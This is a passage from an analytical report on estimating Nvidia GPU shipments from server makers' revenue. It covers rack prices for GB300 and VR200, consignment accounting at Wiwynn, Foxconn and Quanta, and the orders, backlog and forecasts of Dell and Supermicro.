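| Part | GB300 | VR200 | Increase | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,520 | 3,960 | 1,440 | 38% |
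| CPUs | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| Networking chips | 326 | 720 | 394 | 10% |
| Memory | 374 | 2,002 | 1,628 | 43% |
| Cooling and power supply | 122 | 148 | 26 | 1% |
| Circuit boards, chip substrates and capacitors | 48 | 141 | 94 | 2% |
| Other parts | 402 | 623 | 221 | 6% |
| Final rack assembly | 22 | 29 | 6 | Under 1% |
| **Total** | **3,995** | **7,803** | **3,809** | **100%** |

Memory accounts for more of the increase than the GPUs do. It makes up 9 percent of the price of a GB300 rack and 26 percent of the price of a VR200 rack. If the memory in a VR200 cost the same as in a GB300, the VR200 would cost about $6.2 million, 55 percent more than the GB300 instead of 95 percent more. The bank attributes the rise to both more memory and higher memory prices, but doesn't separate the two effects.

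These numbers probably understate the effect of memory prices. The GPU package contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose cost should be part of the $55,000 that Morgan Stanley assigns to each Rubin GPU. The memory line seems to cover the modules that serve the CPUs and the rack's storage. If HBM becomes more expensive and Nvidia passes the cost on, the increase will appear in the GPU line.

Some of the memory bill is also Nvidia's profit. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to buy the CPU memory modules and resell them at a 70 percent gross margin. The rack would cost about $6.7 million if the cloud company bought the modules itself, so Nvidia must be charging around $1.1 million for them. At that margin, they would cost Nvidia about $330,000. The remaining $770,000 is a fifth of the price increase from GB300 to VR200, and it raises ODM revenue without adding any GPUs or memory.

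Very little of the extra money pays for the ODM's own work. Morgan Stanley puts that work, including testing and the cooling parts an ODM can supply, at $108,213 for a GB300 rack and $149,646 for a VR200 rack. That is a 38 percent increase, while the price of the rack rises 95 percent. The change of generation therefore raises an ODM's gross profit by a smaller percentage than its revenue. But gross profit would still rise by more than a third if the ODM shipped the same number of racks, so it isn't a reliable measure of volume either.

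### Revenue growth without more chips

Suppose an ODM ships 5,000 racks in each of two quarters, GB300s in the first and VR200s in the second. Its rack revenue rises from $20.0 billion to $39.0 billion, but it delivers 360,000 GPUs in both quarters. An analyst who kept using the GB300 price would report 703,000 GPUs for the second quarter.

On its November call, Quanta said it expected to ship slightly fewer high-density AI racks in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third because customers were changing from one generation to the next. It still expected AI server revenue to rise because the new racks cost more. If Quanta is right, a formula that divides revenue by a fixed price will show an increase in GPUs in a quarter when the company shipped fewer racks.

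TrendForce's forecast for the whole market implies a similar change. The firm expects NVL72 shipments to grow by at least 50 percent in 2027 and their value to rise by 214 percent, to more than $710 billion, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *集邦咨询：英伟达(NVDA.US)AI机柜产品世代交替 预估2027年NVL72产值贡献可突破7100亿美元* (2026). That is 3.14 times the 2026 value for about 1.5 times as many racks, so the average rack would bring in about 2.1 times as much. This is slightly more than Morgan Stanley's near-doubling, possibly because TrendForce also includes some Rubin Ultra racks, the generation after VR200, and expects wafers and HBM to become more expensive.

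When an ODM sells both generations in one quarter, each needs its own calculation. With *s* as the fraction of rack revenue that comes from VR200s, the number of racks is

racks = rack revenue × [(1 − *s*) ÷ $3.99 million + *s* ÷ $7.80 million].

If half of Quanta's $22.99 billion had come from each generation, the total at these prices would be about 4,350 racks, two-thirds of them GB300s. Dividing all of the revenue by the midpoint of the two prices, $5.90 million, gives only 3,900. That is too low because the midpoint is the average price per rack only if equal numbers of each generation were sold.

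Little public information is available for estimating *s* for a single ODM. Nvidia's Rubin revenue covers all its customers, and Nvidia records it before the ODM ships a rack. *4Q26伺服器出貨續強 Vera Rubin供應受限、Arm架構CPU成主角* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology news and research company DIGITIMES, described Rubin supply as constrained in the fourth quarter, so the change of generation may take longer than product announcements suggest.

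A higher price per GPU partly reflects greater computing power, since a Rubin GPU does more work than a Blackwell one. Paying more for the same memory adds no computing power. Revenue growth combines both price increases and doesn't measure how much faster the new machines are.

### The mix of servers

The mix of Nvidia racks, eight-GPU servers, racks of custom chips (ASICs) and ordinary servers in the ODMs' revenue changed during 2026. Lee (2026) reported in *New GPU and ASIC platforms to drive stronger server shipments in 2H26* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin, AMD's Helios rack, Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's TPU were all entering mass production in June.

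In late August, Taiwan's manufacturers were waiting for Rubin racks to ship in volume. *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (Lee, 2026) names three products that made up for the missing revenue: Nvidia's existing Blackwell racks, custom-chip servers (chiefly for Google and Amazon), and ordinary servers. August falls in the middle of the quarter used for the worked example. If Quanta followed the industry's pattern, its AI share may have been below the annual average, and more of its AI revenue may have come from custom chips. Either would make 414,000 too high as a count of Nvidia GPUs.

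Other evidence points to a changeover at the same time. Wistron's revenue fell by 17 percent in September, which the company attributed to a high August figure and a change of products and technology (黃, 2026, *六大ODM廠營收》鴻海9月首破兆元、廣達緯創業績近翻倍 股價誰有表現機會？*).

Treating eight-GPU servers as racks undercounts their GPUs by a limited amount. A GB300 rack brings in $55,500 per GPU. If Nvidia charges about $35,000 for a Blackwell GPU in either format, as Morgan Stanley estimates for the GB300, a server that includes the GPUs can't bring in much less than $35,000 per GPU. The undercount is then at most about 37 percent, and probably much less, since these servers also need CPUs, memory and cooling. If they made up a fifth of Quanta's AI revenue, the correct GPU total would be at most 12 percent higher than the estimate.

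**Custom chips** can cause a larger error, making the Nvidia count too high and the total accelerator count too low. Prices of TPU and Trainium servers are harder to find, so the $20,000 of ODM revenue per chip used here is only an illustration. If a fifth of Quanta's AI revenue came from such servers, that $4.6 billion would represent 230,000 custom chips, but the worked example counts it as 83,000 Nvidia GPUs. The corrected count would be 331,000 Nvidia GPUs and 561,000 accelerators in all, compared with the original 414,000. The combined total is also a poor measure of computing power, because a custom chip may do much less or more work than a GPU.

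KGI wrote in late 2025 that Quanta had won several custom-chip server projects, and SETN's *明年迎Vera Rubin放量潮！「這檔老AI」目標價卻遭調降 法人揭致命關鍵* (2026) cites a broker that counts custom chips among Quanta's main sources of growth. The formula should therefore have a separate term for each family of chips, with its own price and number of accelerators per rack. An analyst who lacks these figures for custom chips can leave those chips out of the total and give a range for Nvidia GPUs alone.

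Most servers are **ordinary servers**, which contain no accelerators. A broker's forecast in SETN's *黃仁勳復職後 老AI股回神精選3檔* (2026) puts worldwide server shipments in 2027 at 25.2 million, of which 5.5 million, or 22 percent, are AI servers. Morgan Stanley estimates that even Wiwynn, which specializes in servers, gets less than half of its revenue from AI, with the share falling from 48 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026. Applying the 2025 share to Wiwynn's 2026 revenue would therefore overstate its AI sales by 9 percent.

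Server unit counts can't fix the problem. Worldwide shipments of all servers fell 0.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026 because CPUs, memory and chip substrates were scarce, according to DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：美系雲端Arm架構新機發力 4Q26全球伺服器將季增5.5%* (2026). In the same quarter, revenue rose 7.6 percent at Quanta and 28.3 percent at Wistron. More AI racks could explain the difference, but so could higher prices, which DIGITIMES gave as one reason for the weaker shipments of brand-name servers. If an ODM sells the same ordinary servers at higher prices, its revenue rises, and an estimate that assumes a fixed AI share of revenue wrongly counts part of the increase as additional GPUs.

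DIGITIMES forecast the opposite for the fourth quarter, with server shipments rising 5.5 percent to 4.89 million, the fastest quarterly growth of 2026. It expected much of this growth to come from American cloud companies' new machines with Arm CPUs, which compete with the x86 chips in most servers. If many of these machines are ordinary servers, part of the ODMs' revenue growth at the end of 2026 will again be unrelated to accelerators.

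## When chips or memory are left out of reported revenue

In the alternative to consignment, which the industry calls "buy-and-sell", the assembler buys the chips, builds them into a rack and includes their cost in the price. Agency purchasing affects revenue in much the same way as consignment, because the assembler orders the parts on the customer's behalf and doesn't count the cost it passes on as sales.

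Under IFRS 15, the international standard on revenue, a company that controls goods before they pass to the customer is a "principal" and books the full price, while one that only arranges for someone else to supply them is an "agent" and books its fee. Signs of a principal include carrying the risk of unsold stock, being free to set the price and having the main responsibility for delivery. A company that combines bought parts into its own product normally controls those parts first, so an ODM that buys GPUs and sells finished racks books the rack's full price. If the GPUs are consigned to the ODM, it never controls them, so its revenue excludes their value.

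Morgan Stanley's cost estimates show how much this matters for one GB300 rack. The table holds the assembler's contribution at $108,213 and changes only what the customer buys. The bank treats all of that contribution as gross profit, although some must pay for labor. The last column shows the estimate an analyst unaware of the arrangement would get by dividing the assembler's revenue by the full price of a rack and multiplying by 72, the number of GPUs in each rack.

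| Parts the customer buys | Assembler's revenue | Gross margin | GPUs the analyst would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,994,551 | 2.7% | 72 |
| Memory | $3,620,612 | 3.0% | 65 |
| GPUs | $1,474,551 | 7.3% | 27 |
| GPUs, CPUs and networking chips | $968,751 | 11.2% | 17 |
| All of these chips and the memory | $594,812 | 18.2% | 11 |

Consignment can also hide a change of hardware generation. An ODM would report about $3.84 million in revenue for a VR200 rack with customer-owned GPUs, only 4 percent less than for a GB300 rack whose GPUs it resells. If it switched from GB300 to VR200 and from resale to consignment at the same time, its reported revenue per rack would barely change.

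### Why assemblers and customers want the change

The parts in a GB300 rack cost the assembler about $3.89 million, 36 times the contribution it earns on them. If it paid for the parts 60 days before the customer paid for the rack, and borrowed the money at 5 percent a year, interest would cost about $32,000, or 30 percent of that contribution. A 2.8 percent fall in the value of the parts before resale would equal the whole contribution.

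Rising prices make both problems worse. DIGITIMES wrote that more expensive memory and processors were reducing ODMs' gross margins and increasing their need for working capital, the money tied up between paying suppliers and collecting from customers. Quanta's revenue rose 66.6 percent from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, but its gross profit rose only 0.6 percent, according to Quartr's *Quanta Computer (2382) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Its gross margin fell from 7.92 to 4.78 percent, below the 6 percent that KGI (2026) had forecast in February. One-off costs of trial production contributed to the fall, but Quanta was clearly handling far more expensive parts without earning much more from them.

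Foxconn had a similar problem with cash. Its free cash outflow in the first half of 2026 was about NT$150 billion, because of higher working capital and NT$80.9 billion of capital spending, according to *鴻海AI伺服器營收放大* (謝, 2026), a column summarizing a broker's research. Consignment would reduce the working capital. It would also raise the gross margin, but only because the same profit would be divided by a smaller revenue.

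Customers have less obvious reasons to agree, because they take on the cost and risk that the assembler gives up. Morgan Stanley found that more of them were willing to share the burden. Large cloud companies can probably borrow more cheaply than an ODM. A company that buys its own memory can also choose the supplier and avoid a reseller's markup.

### Wiwynn's change in April 2026

The clearest case is a change Wiwynn (2026) announced on 7 May with its first-quarter results. From April, it bought memory for "certain customers" under a "procurement agency model" and left that memory out of revenue. April revenue fell 16.1 percent from March, to NT$82.7 billion, but Wiwynn said it had shipped more server racks than in March, at better margins, and expected no effect on full-year profit. An agent would book the memory this way under IFRS 15, though the statement doesn't name an accounting standard.

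Wiwynn didn't say how many racks it had shipped, so the evidence for the monthly increase is the company's own statement. The later results in Wiwynn's *Investors* (2026) are consistent with that statement.

| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Gross profit (NT$ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 266.8 | 23.5 | 8.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 292.4 | 21.1 | 7.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 276.5 | 20.9 | 7.6% |
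| Q2 2026 | 278.2 | 25.8 | 9.3% |
| Q3 2026 | 434.6 | 38.6 | 8.9% |

Wiwynn's revenue rose 0.6 percent from the first quarter to the second, while its gross profit rose 23 percent. The company said a new way of buying components had helped lift its margin to 9.3 percent (Lee, 2026, *Wiwynn raises Q2 margin as customer procurement shifts take hold*).

Nobody could have detected the change from monthly sales alone, because Wiwynn's revenue also fell from March to April in the two previous years, by 26 percent in 2025 and 17 percent in 2024. Year-over-year growth didn't reveal it either, since it rose from 13.9 percent in March 2026 to 29.7 percent in April.

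The amount of memory left out is uncertain. If Wiwynn shipped at least as much in April as in March, with the same mix and prices, the missing revenue was at least NT$15.9 billion, or 16 percent of what it would otherwise have reported. A second method is to divide the second quarter's gross profit by the margin Wiwynn would have earned without the change. Using the first quarter's margin gives revenue of NT$341 billion, of which NT$63 billion, or 18 percent, is missing. But using the margin from the third quarter of 2025 gives only 5 percent, and using the fourth quarter's gives 22 percent. Wiwynn's margin varied too much before the change for this method to establish how much revenue is missing.

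Leaving out memory will affect year-over-year growth rates for a year. The 62.9 percent rise in Wiwynn's third-quarter revenue compares a 2026 figure that leaves out some memory with a 2025 figure that includes it. If the missing share was still 16 percent, growth on the old basis would have been about 94 percent. The lower rate may be closer to the growth in machines, because rising memory prices would have inflated the higher one. Wistron's sales have the same break, since they include Wiwynn's.

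Wiwynn still needed cash under the new arrangement. In November its board approved issuing up to 18 million new shares to replenish working capital.

### How far Foxconn and Quanta have gone

Foxconn was the first large ODM to discuss consignment with investors, according to Morgan Stanley. On its fourth-quarter 2025 call on 16 March 2026, Foxconn predicted flat cloud revenue for the first quarter because customers were consigning a larger share of AI servers, according to KGI's *4Q25 EPS 不如預期，但利潤率較佳；2026 年 AI 伺服器成長展望正向* (2026). The same day, its chairman predicted "high double-digit" growth in AI rack shipments for that quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026). The revenue forecast alone would not have shown the expected increase in racks.

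Cloud revenue then fell by 8 percent. Consignment does not explain the whole drop, because KGI's *持續拓展多元化 AI 客戶與產品布局* (2026) reports lower sales of networking products and higher sales of AI servers. Foxconn's custom-chip servers, which the note says use consignment, made up just over 10 percent of AI server revenue, and KGI expected their share to reach 15 to 20 percent later.

Custom-chip servers could make up a much larger share of Foxconn's accelerators than of its AI revenue. In the table for the GB300, an assembler books about $8,300 per GPU if its customer buys all the chips and memory, compared with $55,500 if it resells everything. If Foxconn's custom-chip servers brought in $8,300 per chip and its other AI servers brought in $55,500, 10 percent of AI revenue would represent about 43 percent of its accelerators. The real figure depends on what else is in the custom-chip servers,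 but an analyst can't use the revenue share as a share of units.

By August, 謝's column described consignment as more common in custom-chip projects and only a possibility for future GPU projects. Foxconn said on its November call that third-quarter shipments had grown from a year earlier by about 150 percent for custom-chip servers and 70 percent for GPU servers, according to 郭 (2026), *鴻海Q3營益暴增64%首破千億！雲端占比正式超車消費電子，劉揚偉點名ASIC、CPO成新成長引擎*. If the custom-chip servers were still mostly on consignment, the fastest-growing part of Foxconn's AI business added the least revenue per chip.

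Quanta's plans matter more for counts of Nvidia GPUs. KGI (2026) reported after Quanta's first-quarter results in May 2026 that the company was renegotiating with several customers to move GPU servers from buy-and-sell to consignment. Quanta expected some projects to switch in the second half of the year. Morgan Stanley couldn't tell what share would switch, and Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026), a news account of the bank's report, gives no figure.

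Quanta's accounts show no large shift to consignment by September. Widespread consignment should have raised its gross margin, but the margin fell slightly from the second quarter to the third. A small shift is still possible. If customers supplied the GPUs for a tenth of Quanta's GB300 racks, the margin on all its GB300 racks would rise only from 2.7 to 2.9 percent, and higher notebook costs could easily hide that increase.

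The formula for counting racks can allow for consignment. If *c* is the fraction of GB300 racks with customer-owned GPUs, then

racks = rack revenue ÷ [(1 − *c*) × $3.99 million + *c* × $1.47 million].

Based on Quanta's estimated third-quarter AI revenue of $22.99 billion, the count rises from 414,000 GPUs to about 442,000 if *c* is 0.1, and to 605,000 if *c* is 0.5. The result is a range because Quanta doesn't publish *c*.

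### Finding a break and repairing the series

**Gross margin** is the easiest sign to check, but companies report it only quarterly. It works best for a company that sells little besides servers. Foxconn's revenue rose 46 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its gross profit rose 39 percent (黃, 2026, *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修*). Its gross margin fell by a third of a percentage point even though shipments of custom-chip servers more than doubled, because higher material costs and the mix of products outweighed any boost to the margin from consignment.

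Gross profit in dollars is more useful for correcting the series, because it should stay roughly the same when a different company buys the parts. An analyst can use its growth as a rough guide to volume growth across the break. For Wiwynn, this suggests growth of up to 23 percent from the first quarter to the second, instead of almost none. But gross profit also rises when an ODM gets better prices or sells more complex racks, and it may fall if the customer pays a lower fee once the ODM no longer finances the parts.

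**Inventories** should fall when customers supply the chips, since the assembler no longer owns them. The usual ratio of inventories to cost of sales may not show this, because consignment lowers both. Stockpiling can also hide the fall. Morgan Stanley found ODMs building up parts in May 2026 ahead of the Rubin launch. Even a clear drop reflects only the value of parts held on one day, so it doesn't show how much revenue is missing from the quarter.

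**Payables**, the money a company owes its suppliers, can help distinguish consignment from agency purchasing. Under consignment, the customer buys the chips, so the assembler owes the chip supplier nothing. An assembler that buys memory as an agent may still owe the memory maker until its customer pays, so its payables can stay high while its revenue and cost of sales fall. Changes in payment terms also shift payables relative to revenue, and payables don't measure how many parts passed through the factory.

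**Comments on volume** are the only sign here that measures shipments directly. If a company shipped 1,000 racks in the last quarter before the change and then reports 20 percent growth in shipments, it shipped 1,200 the next quarter, regardless of how revenue changed. Companies are seldom that exact. Wiwynn gave only the direction for April, and "high double-digit" could cover a wide range of growth rates. An analyst who links several quarters this way also carries each quarter's error into the next.

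The best fix would be for the company to publish revenue for the same period both with and without the chips or memory. Wiwynn adjusted its 2025 earnings per share after a share issue, but its revenue table still compares 2026 figures with apparently unadjusted 2025 figures.

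## What Dell's and Supermicro's results add

Dell publishes its revenue from AI servers, a figure that analysts have to estimate for Taiwan's manufacturers. Dell (2026) reported in November that this revenue was $22.0 billion in the quarter to 30 October 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Dell also publishes its new AI server orders, which were $60.2 billion in that quarter, and its AI backlog (orders accepted but not yet shipped), which was $132.3 billion. Supermicro gives less detail, but AI systems bring in so much of its revenue that its total revenue is a fair guide to its AI sales.

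Dell began reporting AI server sales separately fairly recently. In November 2025, Dell (2025) still combined AI servers, ordinary servers and networking equipment in one revenue figure of $10.1 billion. A year later the same products brought in $37.0 billion. Ordinary servers and networking accounted for about $10.5 billion, or 39 percent, of the $26.9 billion increase. An analyst who saw only the combined figure and credited all the growth to AI would have overstated the growth in AI sales by more than 60 percent. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron usually report only a combined figure.

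Dell's customers also differ from those of the Taiwanese manufacturers, which sell mostly to the largest cloud companies. On its September results call, Dell (2026) said demand was growing from neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing power), governments and ordinary businesses. Its sales therefore cover buyers who are hard to see in the Taiwanese manufacturers' accounts, but adding the two together would count some machines twice, because Dell buys many of its machines from those manufacturers.

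### Dell's orders, shipments and backlog

The table gives Dell's AI server figures since early 2025, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter ending | Orders | Shipments | Revenue | Closing backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 12.1 | 1.8 | – | 14.4 |
| August 2025 | 5.6 | 8.2 | – | 11.7 |
| October 2025 | 12.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| January 2026 | 34.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 43 |
| May 2026 | 24.4 | – | about 16.1 | 51.3 |
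| July 2026 | 60.9 | – | 16.4 | 95 |
| October 2026 | 60.2 | – | 22.0 | 132.3 |

The order and revenue figures for the quarter to May 2026 are calculated from other figures. Dell said in September that it had booked $131.7 billion of orders over the previous 12 months, and subtracting the other three quarters' orders leaves $24.4 billion. The revenue figure is the amount that reconciles that quarter's orders with the change in its backlog.

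Shipments and revenue differ slightly. Dell reported shipments of AI servers during fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 January 2026, and now reports revenue. For the last quarter of that year, MetaTrader's *DELL Q4 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise Y/Y, Shares Up* lists $9.5 billion of shipments, while Dell (2026) reports $8.95 billion of AI server revenue. The gap for the whole year was about the same, $25.2 billion against $24.7 billion, so nearly all of it arose in the final quarter. Some machines probably shipped late in January and hadn't yet met the conditions for booking a sale.

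The backlog should follow a simple identity:

closing backlog = opening backlog + orders − shipments.

Dell's backlog at the start of a quarter, plus new orders, minus shipments, should equal its backlog at the end. For the quarter to January 2026, this gives $18.4 billion + $34.1 billion − $9.5 billion = $43.0 billion, which is the backlog Dell reported. For the quarter to October 2026, using revenue instead of shipments, it gives $95 billion + $60.2 billion − $22.0 billion = $133.2 billion, which is $0.9 billion more than the $132.3 billion Dell reported.

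Rounding explains part of the difference, because Dell gave the July backlog only to the nearest billion. Combining the last two quarters removes the July figure from the calculation. Dell started with a backlog of $51.3 billion in May, took $121.1 billion of orders and booked $38.4 billion of revenue, so it should have finished with a backlog of $134.0 billion. The remaining gap is $1.7 billion, which is too large to come from rounding.

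Dell did not explain the gap. It would be $0.8 billion if shipments exceeded revenue by 2 percent, as they did over fiscal 2026, and $2.3 billion if they exceeded it by 6 percent, as in the January quarter. The actual gap falls between these two figures, so the change from shipments to revenue could account for all of it. Cancelled orders or lower prices on existing orders would also reduce the backlog without adding revenue.

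A gap of this size hardly matters for measuring deployment, since it is little more than 1 percent of the backlog. But the identity can't show whether the orders are sound. If Dell accepted a large order from a company that could never pay for it, Dell would count it in both orders and backlog, and the identity would still hold.

### Orders as a predictor of shipments

Orders are a poor guide to what Dell ships in the same quarter. From the May to the August quarter of 2025, orders fell by more than half while shipments more than quadrupled. A year later, orders rose by 150 percent in one quarter, while revenue rose by about 2 percent. In May 2025, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, had warned that demand and shipments would be lumpy, according to Constellation Research's *Dell Technologies continues to ride AI infrastructure wave with strong Q1*.

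The table allows a rough estimate of the delay between order and shipment. If Dell fills orders in the sequence it receives them, it would have finished the October 2025 backlog of $18.4 billion in late March 2026, less than five months later, and the January 2026 backlog of $43 billion in mid-September, after seven and a half months. Dell can fill a newer order first if the parts are available or the customer's building is ready, so individual waits must vary widely, but the average wait has clearly grown.

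The latest backlog equals six quarters of revenue at the October rate, or a year and a half. Dell will probably ship it sooner than that. The same calculation in October 2025 gave about ten months, but Dell needed only half that time because its shipments kept growing.

Several things hold shipments back, including a shortage of parts. Dell said in September that it could not get enough of them, above all the two main kinds of memory chip, DRAM and NAND. Futurum Group's *Dell Q1 FY 2027* had already described memory as the main limit on how quickly Dell could ship its backlog. Dell had responded by moving memory from PCs to servers, which helped it raise its sales forecast for the second half of the year. Its AI server shipments therefore depend partly on how it divides scarce parts among its products, which can't be inferred from orders.

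The shortage also inflates orders relative to shipments. Clarke told analysts on the same call that customers were ordering further ahead to secure supply. When a company that used to order six months before delivery switches to twelve, its orders jump once, even if it wants no more machines per year than before. Some of the rise in Dell's orders to $60 billion a quarter must come from this, but it's impossible to tell how much without delivery dates, which Dell doesn't publish.

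Price matters too, because Dell counts orders in dollars. Its orders in the October 2026 quarter were 4.9 times those of a year earlier. *Dell Technologies Inc. Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the earlier quarter's call, notes a shift towards GB300 systems. If all the earlier orders were for GB300 racks and all the later ones were for Rubin racks, which cost almost twice as much by Morgan Stanley's estimates, the number of GPUs ordered would be only 2.5 times as high. The real orders were surely more mixed, so the number of GPUs probably grew by more than that.

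Finally, the customer needs somewhere to put the racks. In *Dell Technologies Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, management said that power, cooling and data center readiness made AI demand uneven. Burke (2026) reported in *Dell AI Backlog Hits $132.3B* that Dell now checks these, along with the buyer's finances, before it accepts an order. Clarke said that no customers had rescheduled and that the backlog was "very firm". This eases concern about cancellations, but Dell is describing its own orders, and it won't ship most of them until 2027 or later.

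Dell's forecasts for the next quarter have been much more useful than its orders, presumably because it knows which parts it will receive. In November 2025 it expected to ship about $9.4 billion of AI servers in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest's *Dell Raises FY26 AI Infrastructure Outlook as AI Server Shipments Surge*. Dell ended up shipping $9.5 billion. In September 2026 it forecast $19 billion of AI server revenue and recorded $22.0 billion, 16 percent more.

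Full-year forecasts have been less accurate. In February 2026, Dell expected about $50 billion of AI server revenue in fiscal 2027. By September the forecast was $74 billion, and in November Dell raised it to $78 billion, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026). The new forecast implies about $23.5 billion in the quarter to January 2027, only 7 percent more than in the previous quarter, when the backlog grew by $37 billion.

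Inventories are another sign of coming shipments, though a vague one. Dell's reached $29.4 billion in October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). They had almost tripled in nine months, from $10.4 billion at the end of January, a balance the article wrongly dates to "a year ago". The increase doesn't measure finished AI racks, because inventories also include parts for PCs and ordinary servers, and memory had become much more expensive.

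### Supermicro's forecasts and its largest customer

Supermicro's results show how changes to an order can delay a shipment. In October 2025 the company announced that its revenue for July to September would be about $5 billion, below its forecast of $6 billion to $7 billion. It said customers had upgraded their orders to newer designs, which moved some expected sales into the next quarter.

This was Supermicro's second such miss of 2025, after one in the first three months, when customers put off deciding which generation of hardware to buy. The table compares its forecasts with its results for each quarter of 2025, in billions of dollars.

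| Quarter | Forecast | Result | Difference from middle of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 5.0–6.0 | 4.6 | −16% |
| April–June 2025 | 5.6–6.4 | 5.8 | −3% |
| July–September 2025 | 6.0–7.0 | 5.0 | −23% |
| October–December 2025 | 10.0–11.0 | 12.7 | +21% |

The errors nearly cancel over the year. The midpoints of the four forecasts add up to $28.5 billion and the results to $28.1 billion. This is partly luck, because Supermicro made the last forecast after the October shortfall and had presumably already included the delayed sales in it. Even so, the pattern fits late shipments much better than lost ones. Within three months, it was clear that the October announcement had not been a sign of falling demand for GPUs.

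One buyer can cause swings of this size. Supermicro told investors in February 2026 that a single data center customer accounted for about 63 percent of its revenue in the December quarter, or roughly $8 billion. That is more than its sales to all customers in the previous quarter. If shipments to that customer were spread evenly over the 13 weeks, a two-week delay would have moved about $1.2 billion into the next quarter, close to the whole October shortfall. More than 90 percent of the quarter's revenue came from AI systems with GPUs, so sales of other products could have offset little of the delay.

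Supermicro's results in 2026 were just as uneven. Its revenue rose 79 percent in one quarter, from $11.1 billion in April–June to $19.9 billion in July–September, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This time Supermicro beat its forecast, as it had told investors to expect on 20 October, two weeks before the full results (dpa-AFX's *Super Micro Computer Expects Q1 Revenue Above Previous Guidance*, 2026).

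Revenue probably grew faster than the number of machines sold. Supermicro's gross margin fell from 17.5 to 12.7 percent between the two quarters, so its gross profit rose only 30 percent, from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion. A few very large, low-margin orders could explain this, as could more expensive parts. Supermicro's operations also used $434 million of cash in a quarter when it earned $1.6 billion, perhaps because it paid for parts and racks before its customers paid.

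Supermicro expects sales of $19.5 billion to $21.5 billion in October to December 2026 and $72 billion to $82 billion for the fiscal year to June 2027. If the December quarter comes in at the middle of its range, the next two quarters would average between $15.8 billion, a fall of about 23%, and $20.8 billion, a slight rise. The forecast is wide enough that, even with Supermicro's large order book, it doesn't show whether shipments will grow or shrink in the first half of 2027.

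Supermicro's record suggests that a large backlog like Dell's makes high shipments likely over the next year or two, as long as customers can pay and have power, but is little help in predicting which quarter the shipments will happen in. Timing is particularly hard to predict when a new generation of GPUs is arriving, because buyers have a reason to change their orders. Both of Supermicro's misses involved such changes, and Dell built up most of its backlog just as Rubin was replacing Blackwell.

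### From Dell's revenue to a number of GPUs

Dell's figures make it easier to convert revenue into a number of accelerators, because analysts no longer have to guess the share of revenue that comes from AI servers, though they still have to guess the price per rack and the mix of products.

Dell's prices include its own markup, which can be roughly estimated from Supermicro's gross margins. Those margins were 9.3 percent in July to September 2025 and 12.7 percent a year later, equivalent to markups of about 10 and 15 percent over cost. The table uses 10 percent because Dell's largest buyers can probably negotiate low prices. It adds this markup to Morgan Stanley's ODM prices of $3.99 million for a GB300 rack and $7.80 million for a VR200 rack. Every row converts the $22.0 billion that Dell booked in the quarter to October 2026.

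| Assumptions | GPUs |
|---|---|
| All GB300 racks at the ODM price | 397,000 |
| All GB300 racks, 10% markup | 361,000 |
| 19% of revenue from VR200 racks, 10% markup | 327,000 |
| The same, with 15% of revenue from other products and services | 278,000 |
| All VR200 racks, 10% markup | 185,000 |

The 19 percent is Rubin's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in a quarter that ended five days before Dell's. Dell said in September that it was the first to ship Vera Rubin rack systems, so Rubin's share at Dell could be higher than Nvidia's average. The last row is a limit, not a realistic case, because Dell is very unlikely to have stopped selling Blackwell machines within weeks of the first Rubin shipments.

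The fourth row allows for whatever else an "AI server" sale includes. The 15 percent is an illustration. The ODM prices already cover everything inside the rack, but a customer may also buy network equipment to connect its racks, spare parts, or installation. Dell tests each rack before shipping and sets it up within six hours of delivery, but its results don't show whether the AI server line includes any payment for that work. Some of the machines may not use Nvidia chips, since Dell has also designed AI systems with AMD.

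Dell also sells servers with eight GPUs, which suit a company that wants a few machines in an existing data center. More than 7,500 customers now use Dell's AI Factory, a range of AI hardware, software and services, and most of them can't be buying racks at $4 million each. If eight-GPU servers made up a quarter of Dell's AI revenue, at a lower price of $45,000 per GPU, the estimate in the third row would rise from 327,000 to about 367,000.

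A reasonable range is therefore 280,000 to 400,000 GPUs for the quarter. This is narrower than the range for Quanta, mostly because Dell publishes its AI revenue. Neither company publishes a price per rack, which leaves the same kind of uncertainty in both ranges.

Racks that contain only CPUs could be counted in either server category. They run the software around an AI model, such as the programs an AI agent uses. On the September call, an analyst said he believed Dell counted them as traditional servers, and Clarke discussed their sales in his answer about that category. If Dell does count them that way, they don't inflate the AI figure, but traditional server revenue includes some spending on AI.

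### Comparison with Taiwan's monthly reports

Dell and Supermicro publish later and less often than Taiwan's manufacturers, but Dell gives much more detail about AI.

| | Taiwan's ODMs | Dell | Supermicro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Monthly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Delay after the period ends | Up to 10 days | 25 to 32 days in the last two quarters | 34 days in the last quarter |
| AI server revenue in dollars | Not in the monthly report | Yes | No, but AI systems dominate the total |
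| AI orders and backlog | No | Yes, in dollars | Occasional remarks |
| Forecast of revenue | Usually in words | In dollars, for the quarter and year | In dollars, for the quarter and year |
| Latest quarter | July to September | August to October | July to September |

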